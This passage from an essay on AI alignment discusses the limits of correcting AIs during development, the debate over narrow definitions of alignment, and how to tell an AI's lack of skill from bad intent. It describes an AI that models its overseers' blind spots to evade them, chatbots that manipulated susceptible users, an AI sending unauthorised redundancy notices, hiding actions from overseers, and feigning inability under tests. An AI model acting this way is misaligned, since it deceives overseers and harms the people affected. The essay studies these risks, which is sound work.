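That comparison seems too comforting. A human assistant with a mistaken moral theory misleads one employer, whereas copies of one AI could make the same mistake with every hospital board in the country. That would leave few boards whose judgement could be used for comparison. The hospital could protect itself a little by having two board members read the original figures instead of the AI's reports. If those two kept asking about the villages after the others had stopped, the board would have a reason to check the reports.

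### A ship tested on a lake

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raises a different objection to the self-correction claim, which relies on developers finding, understanding and fixing problems while the AI cooperates. The essay predicts that this process will remove every problem developers can detect, then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the most important ones.

It compares the developers to engineers who have to build a cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no test on the lake is that severe. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and they have to strengthen parts that have never failed. For an AI, the lake is the early period when it has little control, has learned little since its training and hasn't thought much about improving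 itself. The storm comes after the AI has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself.

Machine learning also makes it easy to hide a problem by accident. When developers train an AI not to repeat a bad behaviour, they may remove only the visible sign and leave the cause in place. A cooperative AI can't help much with this, because it too has to guess how it will behave in conditions it has never faced.

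One of the essay's examples resembles the predicted board. A person might guide his behaviour by imagining what a mentor would approve of. If he imagines her in enough detail to know her blind spots, he can avoid everything she would notice while doing things she would reject on reflection. An AI with an accurate model of the board could do the same, and its behaviour would look excellent until one of its plans fell into a blind spot.

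The essay concludes that developing a powerful AI this way is nearly certain to fail. This seems too confident, because the estimate comes from imagining flaws that would pass every test, which the essay says can exaggerate the risk. It also says that every problem developers fix improves the odds somewhat. But it is hard to dispute the essay's narrower claim that correction removes only the mistakes somebody can detect. Mistakes in the monthly reports therefore remain even after the chair's letter is corrected.

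### Whether the distinction hides something urgent

Rohin Shah gave the best case for defining alignment this narrowly, even though an aligned AI can still do a lot of harm. Researchers had usually divided the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted and building a machine that produced it. A small error in the definition could be disastrous, because a powerful machine would exploit it. Shah preferred to divide it into making an AI that tries to help and making that AI good at helping.

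He thought this isolated the most urgent difficulty, since an AI that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. People also show that the first part is possible, because we can easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help us, though we can hardly imagine one who could work out the ideal behaviour for achieving our goals. Slightly worse motives or skills should make an AI only slightly less safe. The division also lets the AI and the person talk during the work, which a definition fixed in advance doesn't easily allow.

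Shah acknowledged that the idea was informal and that little research had been done on it. Many researchers also expected any sufficiently intelligent system to behave as if it were maximising some fixed goal, in which case the old problems would return. He didn't find that argument convincing.

Dai thought the division was useful but objected to what it implied about priorities. Helping people understand their own values and protecting them from manipulation by other AIs both fall under competence, which suggests that engineers can deal with them later, but Dai considered both problems urgent. He also feared that people would misunderstand "alignment", because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had used the word for the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well. Someone who heard that a method achieves alignment might assume it also prevents an AI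 from corrupting people by accident.

Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, wanted "alignment" to mean more than good motives. He thought that if developers have aligned an AI, their moral errors shouldn't automatically lead to catastrophe. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters, and that he shouldn't have called the excluded problems "much less urgent" when he proposed his definition. He added that it wasn't obvious to him that alignment should come first. In a separate discussion under Armstrong's essay, he gave lower priority to problems such as protecting people's values from drifting under an AI's influence, but agreed that they were worth listing explicitly.

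Shah was less hopeful about defending people's values against manipulation, because this takes great skill and people can't wait for an AI to acquire it. He thought the problem was less urgent because it was further away, but the persuasion experiments of 2026 make it look much closer.

Shah's main argument holds up well for most tasks. If a well-meaning AI orders the wrong beds, the board can send them back. The argument is weaker for an AI whose task is to ask people what they want, because clumsy questions can damage the judgement those people would need to correct it. Such an AI needs some skill from the start, however good its motives.

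### Telling lack of skill from lack of will

Developers would have to fix a lack of skill differently from a lack of good intentions. An AI that doesn't notice ambiguity needs better training in understanding people, but the same training might make an AI that notices and doesn't care better at manipulating them.

Tests of behaviour often can't distinguish between the two. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write requests from imaginary users and to grade how AI assistants respond. Among other things, it measures whether an assistant asks clarifying questions and leaves important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for users' control over their own choices, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. More capable models weren't consistently better. This counts against the hope that assistants will learn to ask just by becoming more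 capable, but it doesn't explain why an assistant failed to ask. The assistant may not have noticed that anything was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway because its training rewarded complete answers, as the CharacterFlywheel developers feared theirs would.

The same doubt would arise if an AI exceeded its authority. Suppose the hospital's AI sends redundancy notices that the board hasn't authorised. It may have misjudged the limits of its authority, or it may have knowingly exceeded them. Either would be a good reason to stop using it, but its developers couldn't tell from the notices alone which problem they have to fix.

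Some of the earlier experiments indicate whether a lack of skill was to blame. The digital twins only had to predict what particular people would say, and nothing rewarded them for being wrong, so their errors show a lack of skill. The chatbots that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users' feedback manipulated the susceptible users and behaved well with the rest. They could evidently tell the two groups apart, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the manipulation. In the loan experiment, the model conveyed the applicant's nationality under one kind of training but not under another, which suggests that the cause was what the training rewarded rather than the model's ability.

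Christiano's remarks about the bank suggest that concealment is another sign to look for. An AI that hides an action because it expects an objection understands the overseer well enough to predict one. Developers could also ask a model, separately from its work, to list the ambiguities in a request or the limits of its authority. If the model lists them correctly but ignores them when it acts, developers can rule out ignorance. If it can't list them, it lacks at least the skill, although a model that knew about the test could pretend it couldn't.

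None of these checks would catch the problem with the monthly reports. The AI hid nothing, and if someone had asked it to list the ambiguities in the board's instructions, it could have given a perfect answer without mentioning the averages. To detect that kind of failure, researchers would have to study the people as well as the AI, comparing what those people notice after a year of its questions with what they noticed before.
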